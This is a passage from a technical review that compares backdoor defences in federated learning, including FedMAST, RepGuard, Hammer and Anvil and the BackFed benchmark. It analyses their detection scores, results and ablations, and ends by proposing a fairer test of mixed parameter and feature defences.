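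#### Three votes and a drift record

The server first standardises each structural feature by subtracting the round's median and dividing by the scaled median absolute deviation. The resulting value $z$ has a large magnitude for unusual clients. The server then computes three scores.

The server uses the **round score** to look for a family of features that is unusual for this round. It averages the two most extreme values in each family and takes the highest average as the score.

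The **paired-feature score** uses four fixed pairs, such as the cosine with the round's average and the entropy of the last layer's singular values. For a pair $(a,b)$, the score is

$$\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2},$$

and the server takes the highest of the four. A client with values of 2.5 and 2.5 scores 3.5, more than a client with 3 and 0. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as testing whether two related features remain coherent. In fact the formula adds up two deviations and takes no account of how the features normally vary together.

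The **historical score** measures how unusual the client's features are compared with those of updates accepted in earlier rounds.

Each score has its own threshold, which adapts to the round. The server flags a client if at least two of the three scores exceed their thresholds.

The spectral features have a separate test, the drift record. In each round where client $i$ takes part, the server subtracts the average standardised top share from the average standardised entropy to get $s_i$. It then updates the client's record:

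$$D_i \leftarrow 0.7\,D_i+0.3\,s_i .$$

A client that scores +1 every time has a record of 1. A client that alternates between +1 and −1 ends up near ±0.18, because its deviations mostly cancel. Once a client has appeared five times, the server flags it if its record is above both 0.5 and the 85th percentile of eligible clients. The test can therefore flag up to about 15% of eligible clients even when there is no attack.

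In addition to filtering updates, FedMAST changes how the server combines the accepted ones when a round looks suspicious, taking the median of each weight instead of the average.

#### Results

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and mild label skew (β = 0.9). Averaged over six attacks and complete 200-round runs, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.51% and clean accuracy was 94.84%. Their "method-aware" attack, designed to evade FedMAST, had an ASR of 1.53% against it, 32.84% against FLAME, and over 99% against MultiKrum, AlignIns and plain averaging.

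The following table gives the share of malicious updates that exceeded each threshold separately. The LGA attack aligns each layer's update with honest directions.

| Attack | Round score | Paired features | Historical score | Drift record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 3DFed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LGA | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 89.0% |
| Method-aware attack | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 51.5% |

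On its own, each of the three voting scores caught nearly every malicious update from the method-aware attacker, so the attacker was not well hidden. The test therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who can make even one of those scores look ordinary.

LGA is a better demonstration of combining signals. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the drift record, the share of malicious updates caught fell from 99.7% to 29.6%, and the ASR rose from 1.2% to 24.1%. Ignoring only the sign of the drift raised the ASR to 22.7%. This ablation removes a whole signal, which the published tests of GeminiGuard and FeRA don't do for activations. It shows that two parameter measurements can complement each other, as supporters of mixed defences expect weights and features to do. Removing the paired-feature score had much less effect, raising the ASR in another attack only from 1.5% to 1.8%.

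The training setup may have made detection easier. In the LGA run, accuracy was already 95.7% before the attack began in round 20, so the model had probably been trained beforehand. Honest clients used learning rates of 0.003 to 0.005, while several attacks used 0.05 or 0.1. Honest updates would then be small and similar, and malicious ones would stand out.

FedMAST also excluded 4% to 24% of honest updates, depending on the attack. Five of the 100 client datasets accounted for a third of these wrongful exclusions, and the server rejected 69% of their updates. More severe label skew raised the overall exclusion rate for honest updates under LGA to between 24% and 29%.

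#### What the server needs and the attacker cannot see

FedMAST needs no clean data, but the server must be able to recognise each client from round to round. The identifiers can be pseudonyms as long as they don't change. AlignIns, by contrast, assumes that updates arrive anonymously. FedMAST's drift record also needs each client to take part repeatedly. If a server selects ten thousand phones out of ten million each round, each phone takes part about once in 1,000 rounds and would need about 5,000 rounds to reach five appearances. The drift record therefore suits cross-silo systems much better.

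The server also needs a usable history. The main experiments started with records from 50 attack-free rounds. In a test without these records, the server accepted malicious updates during a two-round warm-up, and the attack success rate reached about 20%. It rejected all 98 malicious updates after that.

The method-aware attacker knows what FedMAST measures but cannot see the current honest updates or the server's stored history, thresholds and drift records, so it has to estimate honest behaviour from models it trains itself. Subramanian and colleagues leave two harder cases for future work: attackers who change identity and attackers who optimise directly against the drift record.

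### Whether the results count against mixed defences

None of the four studies tests a recent mixed defence or one that reads hidden activations, such as FLARE or CrowdGuard. Xu and colleagues compare AlignIns with six defences, and Subramanian and colleagues compare FedMAST with four, but none of these baselines uses feature-space evidence. The results are therefore evidence against simple filters, and against the claim that a server must run the models whenever a simple filter fails. They don't show whether adding activations would improve a richer parameter-only defence.

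The studies of MARS and FedSurrogate come closest to such a comparison, because they include defences that run the models and examine their outputs. Wan and colleagues tested DeepSight (the early partial mix) and BackdoorIndicator. In BackdoorIndicator, the server teaches the global model an extra task on unrelated images before sending it out. Planting a backdoor tends to preserve this learning, so a returned model that still performs the extra task well is suspicious.

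| Attack on CIFAR-10 | DeepSight | BackdoorIndicator | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized updates | 99.9% | 9.3% to 10.3% | 9.4% |
| CerP | 74.2% | 71.9% to 72.0% | 10.0% |
| 3DFed | 98.9% | 96.7% to 97.9% | 9.9% |

In these tests, a good summary of the weights worked clearly better than two ways of using outputs. Abacha and colleagues' comparison with FLShield, which also uses outputs, had a similar result. But the designers of the winning defences ran these comparisons, and FLShield was among the three best defences in Ye and colleagues' independent tests.

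Lyu and colleagues' comparison for GeminiGuard includes two defences with richer parameter evidence, FreqFed and MESAS, which combines several weight-based measurements. GeminiGuard did better than both, but the comparison has a similar gap because it includes none of the four defences described here.

In other comparisons, neither kind of evidence is consistently better. In *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), which attacked federated systems that add noise for privacy, DeepSight, FLAME, MESAS and FLShield all reduced the ASR more than Krum and FreqFed did. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for networks without a central server, tested DeepSight and FLAME against A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger. With IID data, the highest ASR on CIFAR-10 was 22.1% for DeepSight and 40.0% for FLAME, but on traffic signs it was 56.0% for DeepSight and 4.7% for FLAME.

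## Stricter tests: unknown triggers, repeated runs and attackers who know the defence

Most of the results so far come from tests run by each defence's own designers. The adaptive attackers in the GeminiGuard and FeRA tests never faced each signal separately, and the attacker in FedMAST's method-aware test could not see the honest updates. Other studies have used stricter conditions, such as probe data kept separate from everything else, an attacker who sees every honest update, or the same attack run on several schedules. Defences usually look weaker under these conditions, and their ranking often changes.

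### A test without leakage

An evaluation has leakage when a defence benefits from information that a real server would not have. Tusar and Sazid's *When Does Trust Help?*, from October 2026, looks for this problem in network intrusion detection, where clients train a shared model to sort traffic into normal traffic and various kinds of attack. They found three leaks in earlier tests, including an earlier version of their own:

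- Researchers standardised the features using the mean and spread of the whole dataset, so the training data contained information about the test data.
- The server's probe data came from the same pool as the clients' data.
- The server checked the clients' models with the attacker's exact trigger.

Their own protocol computes the mean and spread from the training data alone and gives the server probe data that no client holds. The server doesn't know the trigger but knows an upper limit on the number of attackers.

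Tusar and Sazid also ran every configuration with six random seeds, which set the chance elements of a run. Since all defences faced the same six seeds, the researchers could compare two defences within each seed. If $\bar d$ is the average of the six differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation, the paired test uses

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt6}.$$

Luck that affects both defences equally, such as an easy division of the data, cancels out of the differences.

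The study used ten clients, usually two of them malicious, with fairly strong label skew (β = 0.3). The backdoor made the model classify traffic containing the trigger as normal. The malicious clients also tried to damage the model's general accuracy. Training used one small network and lasted only three or five rounds, so the study doesn't show what happens in long training.

### How RepGuard scores clients

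RepGuard is the defence that Tusar and Sazid built for this study. In each round, the server briefly trains its own copy of the global model on the probe data. It then compares each client's model with this trusted model:

$$s_i=w_r\cos(\bar\phi_i,\bar\phi_0)+w_\ell\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_0)+w_a\,\mathrm{acc}_i .$$

The first term compares the two models' average penultimate-layer activations for each class. The second compares their logits, and the third is the client model's accuracy on the probe data. The three weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a client with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8.

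After discarding the low scorers, the server averages the remaining updates, giving more weight to higher scores, and mixes in the trusted model's update $\delta_0$. If $K$ is the set of clients it keeps, $p$ a chosen power and $\rho$ the trusted update's share, the result is

$$\delta=(1-\rho)\sum_{i\in K}\frac{s_i^{\,p}}{\sum_{j\in K}s_j^{\,p}}\,\delta_i+\rho\,\delta_0 .$$

With ten clients and at most two attackers, RepGuard keeps six. If both attackers are among those six and have average scores, they supply a third of the clients' average. With $\rho=0.4$, their share of the final update falls to a fifth.

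RepGuard computes its scores from activations and outputs and never measures the size or direction of a client's update, so it is not strictly a mixed defence. The trusted update works in parameter space, but it dilutes every client's contribution and doesn't help the server decide which clients to trust.

### Results by label skew, attackers and trigger size

The table gives the ASR on the main dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, for a trigger of size 1. The trigger shifts several traffic features, and size 1 appears to mean a shift of one standard deviation.

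| Condition | No defence | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme label skew (β = 0.1) | 100% | 86% | 48% |
| β = 0.3 | 92% | 99% | 64% |
| β = 1 | 98% | 98% | 58% |
| Similar data (β = 10) | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| One malicious client of ten | 84% | 67% | 49% |
| Two | 94% | 98% | 68% |
| Three | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| Four | 99% | 100% | 64% |

Under extreme label skew, the paired test comparing RepGuard with FLTrust gave a p-value of 0.008, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two defences were equally good. A second test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave 0.06. With six seeds and no ties, a p-value of 0.06 means RepGuard did better in five seeds and worse in the one with the smallest difference. RepGuard's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

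Most filters in earlier experiments did worse as clients' data became less alike. RepGuard showed nearly the opposite pattern, with its weakest result when clients' data was similar. Tusar and Sazid suggest that its scores and trusted update remain more reliable than FLTrust's cosine when useful honest updates are scarce. This could explain RepGuard's lead under extreme skew, but not why it barely helped when honest clients sent similar updates.

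The size of the trigger mattered more than the choice of defence. At size 0.5, the ASR was 10% with RepGuard, 23% with FLTrust and 40% with no defence. From size 2 upward, it was close to 100% in all three cases.

The linear example from the theory section suggests why. There, the trigger's effect on the score is its size multiplied by the malicious change in the weights. To raise the score by 2, a trigger of size 0.5 needs a weight change of 4, while a trigger of size 5 needs only 0.4. A larger trigger therefore lets a malicious client send a more ordinary model. Tusar and Sazid conclude that these defences don't prevent a backdoor but force the attacker to use a more conspicuous trigger. How much protection this gives depends on how far an intruder can alter real traffic without spoiling the intrusion, which they did not test.

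### What the ablation shows about mixing signals

Tusar and Sazid then changed RepGuard one part at a time, again with a trigger of size 1.

| Version | Average ASR | Standard deviation over six seeds |
|---|---|---|
| RepGuard | 49.0% | 28.0 points |
| Server also tests models with the attacker's trigger | 12.0% | 7.3 points |
| No trusted update in the average | 71.2% | 36.1 points |
| Record of earlier trust scores added | 38.8% | 25.0 points |
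| Statistical adjustment of extreme scores added | 37.2% | 34.3 points |

Knowing the trigger made the largest difference, and clean performance stayed about the same. As the theory suggests, running the clients' models can reveal a lot if the server has the right inputs, but it normally doesn't.

Tusar and Sazid go further and attribute the near-zero ASRs reported for this family of defences to the server knowing the trigger. That may be true of earlier intrusion-detection work, but it can't explain the low ASRs of GeminiGuard and FeRA, because their servers used clean probe data. Those two defences were tested on images and text against other attacks, so their results don't contradict the intrusion-detection results.

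Removing the trusted update raised the ASR by 22 percentage points. This suggests that feature-based scoring works better with a safeguard on the weights, although the results vary so much between seeds that the size of the gain is uncertain. It doesn't show that two signals detect more attackers than one, because mixing in a trusted update would weaken a backdoor even if the server chose clients at random. No version adds the trusted update to a plain average without scores. No version removes only the activations from the score either, so their contribution beyond logits and accuracy is unknown.

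The study did include one defence closer to a true mix: P4P, also from 2026, which combines responses to probe inputs with a filter on update norms and a record of each client's past behaviour. Its code is not public, so Tusar and Sazid rebuilt it from the published description. With their version, the ASR was at least 99% on two datasets, and the model classified traffic no better than an undefended one. They blame missing details in the description and their own settings, which probably excluded honest clients with unusual data, and draw no conclusion about the original P4P.

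### An adaptive attacker who gained nothing

RepGuard was also tested against an attacker who knew that the server compared features and who planted the backdoor while keeping the model's activations on clean data close to the global model's. The ASR was 38.7%, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary attack. It stayed between 39% and 44% when the attacker put up to 40 times as much weight on keeping the activations close.

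Tusar and Sazid take this to mean that an attacker can't easily match honest activations and plant the backdoor at the same time. Zhang and colleagues similarly argued that an attacker would have to poison less data or use fewer malicious clients to evade their output-based detector.

The test supports this only weakly. The adaptive attack was slightly less effective even with no defence, with the ASR falling from 83.7% to 79.4%. With FLTrust, the ASR fell from 57.7% to 45.4%, so the gap between FLTrust and RepGuard narrowed. RepGuard's ASR also varied by more than 20 percentage points between seeds, so a modest gain for the attacker could easily go undetected with only six seeds. The attacker also imitated the global model, whereas RepGuard compares clients with the model the server has just trained. Tusar and Sazid describe this attacker as weaker than some recent ones.

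### Differences between datasets

With a strong trigger of size 5, the three datasets gave three different pictures.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, FLTrust | ASR, RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 95.0% | 93.0% | 96.7% |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 33% | About 100% | About 100% |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 99.9% | 58.6% | 57.0% |

On the first dataset, none of the defences stopped the backdoor, but RepGuard produced a better classifier than FLTrust. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts rare and common classes equally, was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for FLTrust and 0.30 without a defence. The difference between RepGuard and FLTrust was statistically significant.

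On NF-ToN-IoT, the backdoor's ASR is three times as high with the defences as without them. Tusar and Sazid explain that the undefended model was a poor classifier that had learned neither its main task nor the backdoor well. A low ASR is therefore a good result only if the model also performs its main task well.

NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 is the only dataset where the defences weakened a strong trigger. RepGuard+, a variant of RepGuard with extra steps, reduced the ASR to 40.0%, but its lead over FLTrust was not statistically significant. With only three seeds, that lead had looked much larger and significant. RepGuard also looked better with fewer seeds under extreme label skew on the main dataset, where its ASR was 36% with three seeds and 48% with six.

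### Hammer and Anvil: combining a filter with a repair

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues assume a far stronger attacker, who knows the defence and all its settings and sees every honest update in the round before sending any malicious ones.

Their theory describes a backdoor attack by its deviation, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. With $n$ clients, $m$ of them malicious,

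$$D=\Bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{\text{honest}}\delta_i\Bigr]-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac1m\sum_{\text{malicious}}\delta_i\Bigr]\Bigr\| .$$

The theory then divides defences into two types:

- The *anvil* is a filter that removes outliers, or an averaging rule that limits the influence of any one client. It works when the deviation is above some value $D_1$.
- The *hammer* is a repair, which trains the merged model further on a small clean dataset to remove the backdoor. It works when the deviation is below some value $D_2$.

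If a filter stops every deviation above 3 and a repair removes every backdoor with a deviation below 2, an attacker can succeed with a deviation between 2 and 3. Lowering the filter's limit to 1.5 would close this gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some filter and some repair overlap in this way. They also argue that defences of the same type miss deviations at the same end of the range, so adding more of them leaves that end unprotected.

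By this classification, a detector that looks for unusual activations is another anvil. Adding it to a weight filter would help only if it lowered $D_1$, by catching malicious updates that lie closer to the honest ones. This is possible because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in activations, but the theory can't be used to predict when this will happen.

The theory also describes each attack by a single distance, which ignores the direction of the change. In the linear example, further training on clean data never alters the weights in the trigger's direction, so this repair would leave the backdoor in place however small its deviation. Repair is more plausible in deep networks, but a small deviation alone doesn't guarantee it.

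#### Results against the fully informed attacker

Fenaux and colleagues tested seven existing or newly adapted defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, and this attacker broke all seven. One malicious client was enough to defeat Krum, norm clipping or the repair on its own. Defeating FLAME took two malicious clients, and defeating Multi-Metrics, which scores updates by two kinds of distance and cosine similarity, took four.

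They then combined the filters with the repair, which retrains the merged model on 2,000 clean images, about 4% of the training data. The table gives the results when eight of the 20 clients were malicious.

| Filter | Malicious clients needed to break the filter alone | ASR with the repair added | Clean accuracy with the repair added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
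| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

The attacker never broke these three combinations, even on data with label skew or on handwritten digits. But Fenaux and colleagues count an ASR below 50% as a success for the defence. The same combinations held the ASR to 3% to 4% against most ordinary attacks, so an ASR of 35.5% means that much of the backdoor survived. Accuracy also fell below the 83% to 85% that undefended models scored under attack.

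Other combinations failed. Norm clipping with the repair failed with four malicious clients. Median-of-means, a robust average, failed with two, the same number as without the repair.

Fenaux and colleagues probably did not test the combinations of filter and repair against the strongest possible attacker. They relied on attacks designed for the filters, arguing that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the filter plus a repair. That follows if a backdoor's deviation alone decides whether it survives the repair. But one backdoor could survive the repair better than another with the same deviation, and an attacker who prepared for the repair might do better.

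*Hammer and Anvil* is good evidence for combining defences that act at different stages, but none of the defences it combines use feature-space evidence. All the filters it tests use only the weights. The repair step runs the merged model on clean images and corrects its answers, without comparing clients' activations. CLIP-Fed has a similar structure but repairs the features directly. Fenaux and colleagues also designed attacks on AlignIns and MARS but did not run them.

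### How schedules, code and measures change the order

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common settings, found that the best defence depended on when malicious clients took part. In one schedule, the server sampled clients at random over 300 rounds, and malicious clients attacked whenever they were picked. In the other, they all attacked in a single round with oversized updates. The table gives the ASR for a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10.

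| Defence | Repeated attack, random rounds | One round, oversized updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% |

Krum is the best of these defences on the first schedule and nearly the worst on the second. Dao and colleagues explain that the oversized updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum treated them as a normal group. Clipping and trimming stop oversized updates easily but do little against malicious updates of normal size.

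Whether a parameter-only filter did better than a partly mixed one could also depend on the dataset. Against the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum, the parameter-only filter, caught 83% of malicious updates and DeepSight caught 10%. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer, DeepSight caught 94% and Multi-Krum caught 26%. Multi-Krum had an advantage because the benchmark supplied it with the number of malicious updates in each round.

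False alarm rates varied just as much. In rounds without any attacker, BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1% of updates, FLAME 39.3% and DeepSight 25.6%. Because BackdoorIndicator flagged nearly every benign update, a high detection rate would not show that it can tell malicious updates from benign ones.

The choice of rounds to report can also change the conclusion. Robust learning rate, another defence, reverses the change to any weight on which too few clients agree. Against the repeated attack, ASR under this defence averaged 11.3% over the last 30 attack rounds but had peaked at 100%. The peak matters if an attacker needs the backdoor only briefly.

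ASR can also count behaviour that no client planted. The IBA attack optimises its trigger against the current global model, and its ASR on CIFAR-10 reached 60% before any malicious client had poisoned the model. Filtering updates cannot remove that part of the ASR. In *BackDFL*, the ASR for IBA was at least 50% in 75% of the combinations of defence, dataset and data split, compared with 21% of them for Neurotoxin.

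Dao and colleagues also found errors in published code. A3FL, another attack with an optimised trigger, became much less effective after they corrected an error in its code. The code for 3DFed included a faulty version of DeepSight that was worse at detecting malicious updates. If Wan and colleagues used that version, their tests may overstate DeepSight's weakness against 3DFed.

### More attackers or a better attack

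DBA, an attack that divides the trigger among several attackers, is a standard test for federated defences. Its reputation comes from a comparison in which four attackers with a piece each did better than one attacker with the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues point out in their November 2026 review that this comparison changes both whether the trigger is divided and the number of attackers.

They separated the effect of adding attackers from that of dividing the trigger in 875 training runs, which included the missing comparison where several attackers all use the whole trigger. Adding attackers raised the ASR in every seed of all 30 settings they measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. When both versions had equal opportunity for tuning, dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, depending partly on the trigger's layout.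 In DBA's own setting, the ASR for one attacker who acted four times was within 6.1 points of the ASR for four attackers who acted once each.

Tuning the attack for only one version of the trigger could produce a large false difference between versions. On Fashion-MNIST, Lian and colleagues first set the amount of malicious training to suit the whole trigger, and the divided trigger's ASR was 53.8 points lower. When they chose the best setting for each version separately, the divided trigger's ASR was 0.8 points higher.

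How well DBA tests a defence therefore depends on details that papers often omit. Of 15 papers that used it, four didn't report the number of DBA attackers, and eight didn't report whether the attackers' participation was forced or sampled. This schedule can determine whether the attack works. In Dao and colleagues' tests on FEMNIST, with randomly sampled attackers and no defence, DBA's ASR was 0.2%, compared with 65.2% for a fixed trigger. A low ASR against that version of DBA wouldn't show that a defence works.

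Testing only the whole trigger can also miss part of the backdoor. In models trained on separate pieces of the trigger, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the whole trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. None of the 15 papers tested single pieces. Lian and colleagues tested them after three kinds of repair and found no model in which a piece still worked after the whole trigger had stopped working, but their results cover only pixel patches in images.

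A defence can also accept most malicious updates and still lower ASR. In their CIFAR-10 runs with the whole trigger, FLTrust admitted 63.5% of malicious updates, but ASR was 20.6%, compared with 87.0% with no defence. FLTrust shrinks and down-weights updates as well as rejecting some, so counting accepted attackers understates its effect.

### Designing a decisive test

Researchers could test whether feature-space evidence adds anything by building four versions of one defence: one with both signals, one with only parameter-space evidence, one with only feature-space evidence, and one with neither. All four would treat suspects the same way. If one version clipped updates or mixed in a trusted update, the others would have to do so too, because these steps can lower the ASR without improving detection.

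The parameter-only version should be as strong as AlignIns, MARS, FedSurrogate or FedMAST, since beating Krum would not show that a server needs activations. A fifth version could combine two different parameter measurements, to check whether any gain comes from the features or just from having a second detector.

Every version of the defence should have the same probe data, which should contain no triggers and be separate from the clients' data and the test data. The parameter-only version could use these data to train a reference update, as FLTrust does. If only the mixed version used the probe data, its advantage might come from the extra information about the task rather than from activations. The researchers should then repeat the test with probe data that match the task less well.

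**False alarms.** Each version should wrongly flag the same share of honest updates, set in runs without an attack and checked again during attacks. The two invented detectors from the theory section, which catch 80% and 70% of malicious updates, show how much this matters. Letting either flag exclude a client raised false alarms from 10% to 19%. To bring the rate back to 10%, each detector must become stricter and flag only about 5% of honest updates. If the errors are independent and the detectors' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the results are:

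| Version | Honest updates flagged | Malicious updates caught, both detectors working | Malicious updates caught, backdoor leaves no trace on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter detector alone | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Either flag, original limits | 19% | 94% | 82% |
| Either flag, stricter limits | 10% | 87% | 70% |

When the two methods are compared at the same false-alarm rate, half of the apparent gain from adding feature evidence disappears. If the features contain no evidence of the backdoor, adding them makes detection worse, because the server has to loosen its parameter check to offset the feature detector's false alarms. A comparison at unequal false-alarm rates would hide this drop in detection.

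*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them outside federated learning, and found that only nine reported how well the attacks were hidden. It recommends testing attacks that differ in where they are hard to detect. Here, that means including some attacks with ordinary weights but unusual activations, some with unusual weights but ordinary activations, and some where both look ordinary. The attacks should run on repeated and single-round schedules, with the same number of malicious updates for every version.

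An adaptive attacker should also get the same time and information to prepare against each version of the defence. An attack tuned only against the parameter filter would favour the mixed defence, much as unequal tuning distorted the comparison between whole and divided triggers. The most informative test uses an attacker who has to pass both checks at once. If keeping the weights ordinary makes it harder to keep the activations ordinary, the mixed version should have a clear advantage in that test.

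Six seeds may be too few. Suppose the difference in ASR between two versions has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across seeds, similar to the variation in RepGuard's results. The true difference would then have to be about 36 points for six paired runs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability would take about 50 runs, which is practical for small networks but would require a lot of compute for large ones.

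Researchers should report the attack success rate (ASR) during the attack, at its peak and after it stops, as well as how often a clean model gives the attacker's label to the same triggered inputs. They should also report clean accuracy for each group of clients, since an average can hide lower accuracy for clients with unusual data. The mixed version would need a lower ASR than both single-signal versions on the same seeds, with the same false-alarm rate and no loss of accuracy for any group. If it only matched the strong parameter-only version, running every client's model on the server would add computation without improving the defence.
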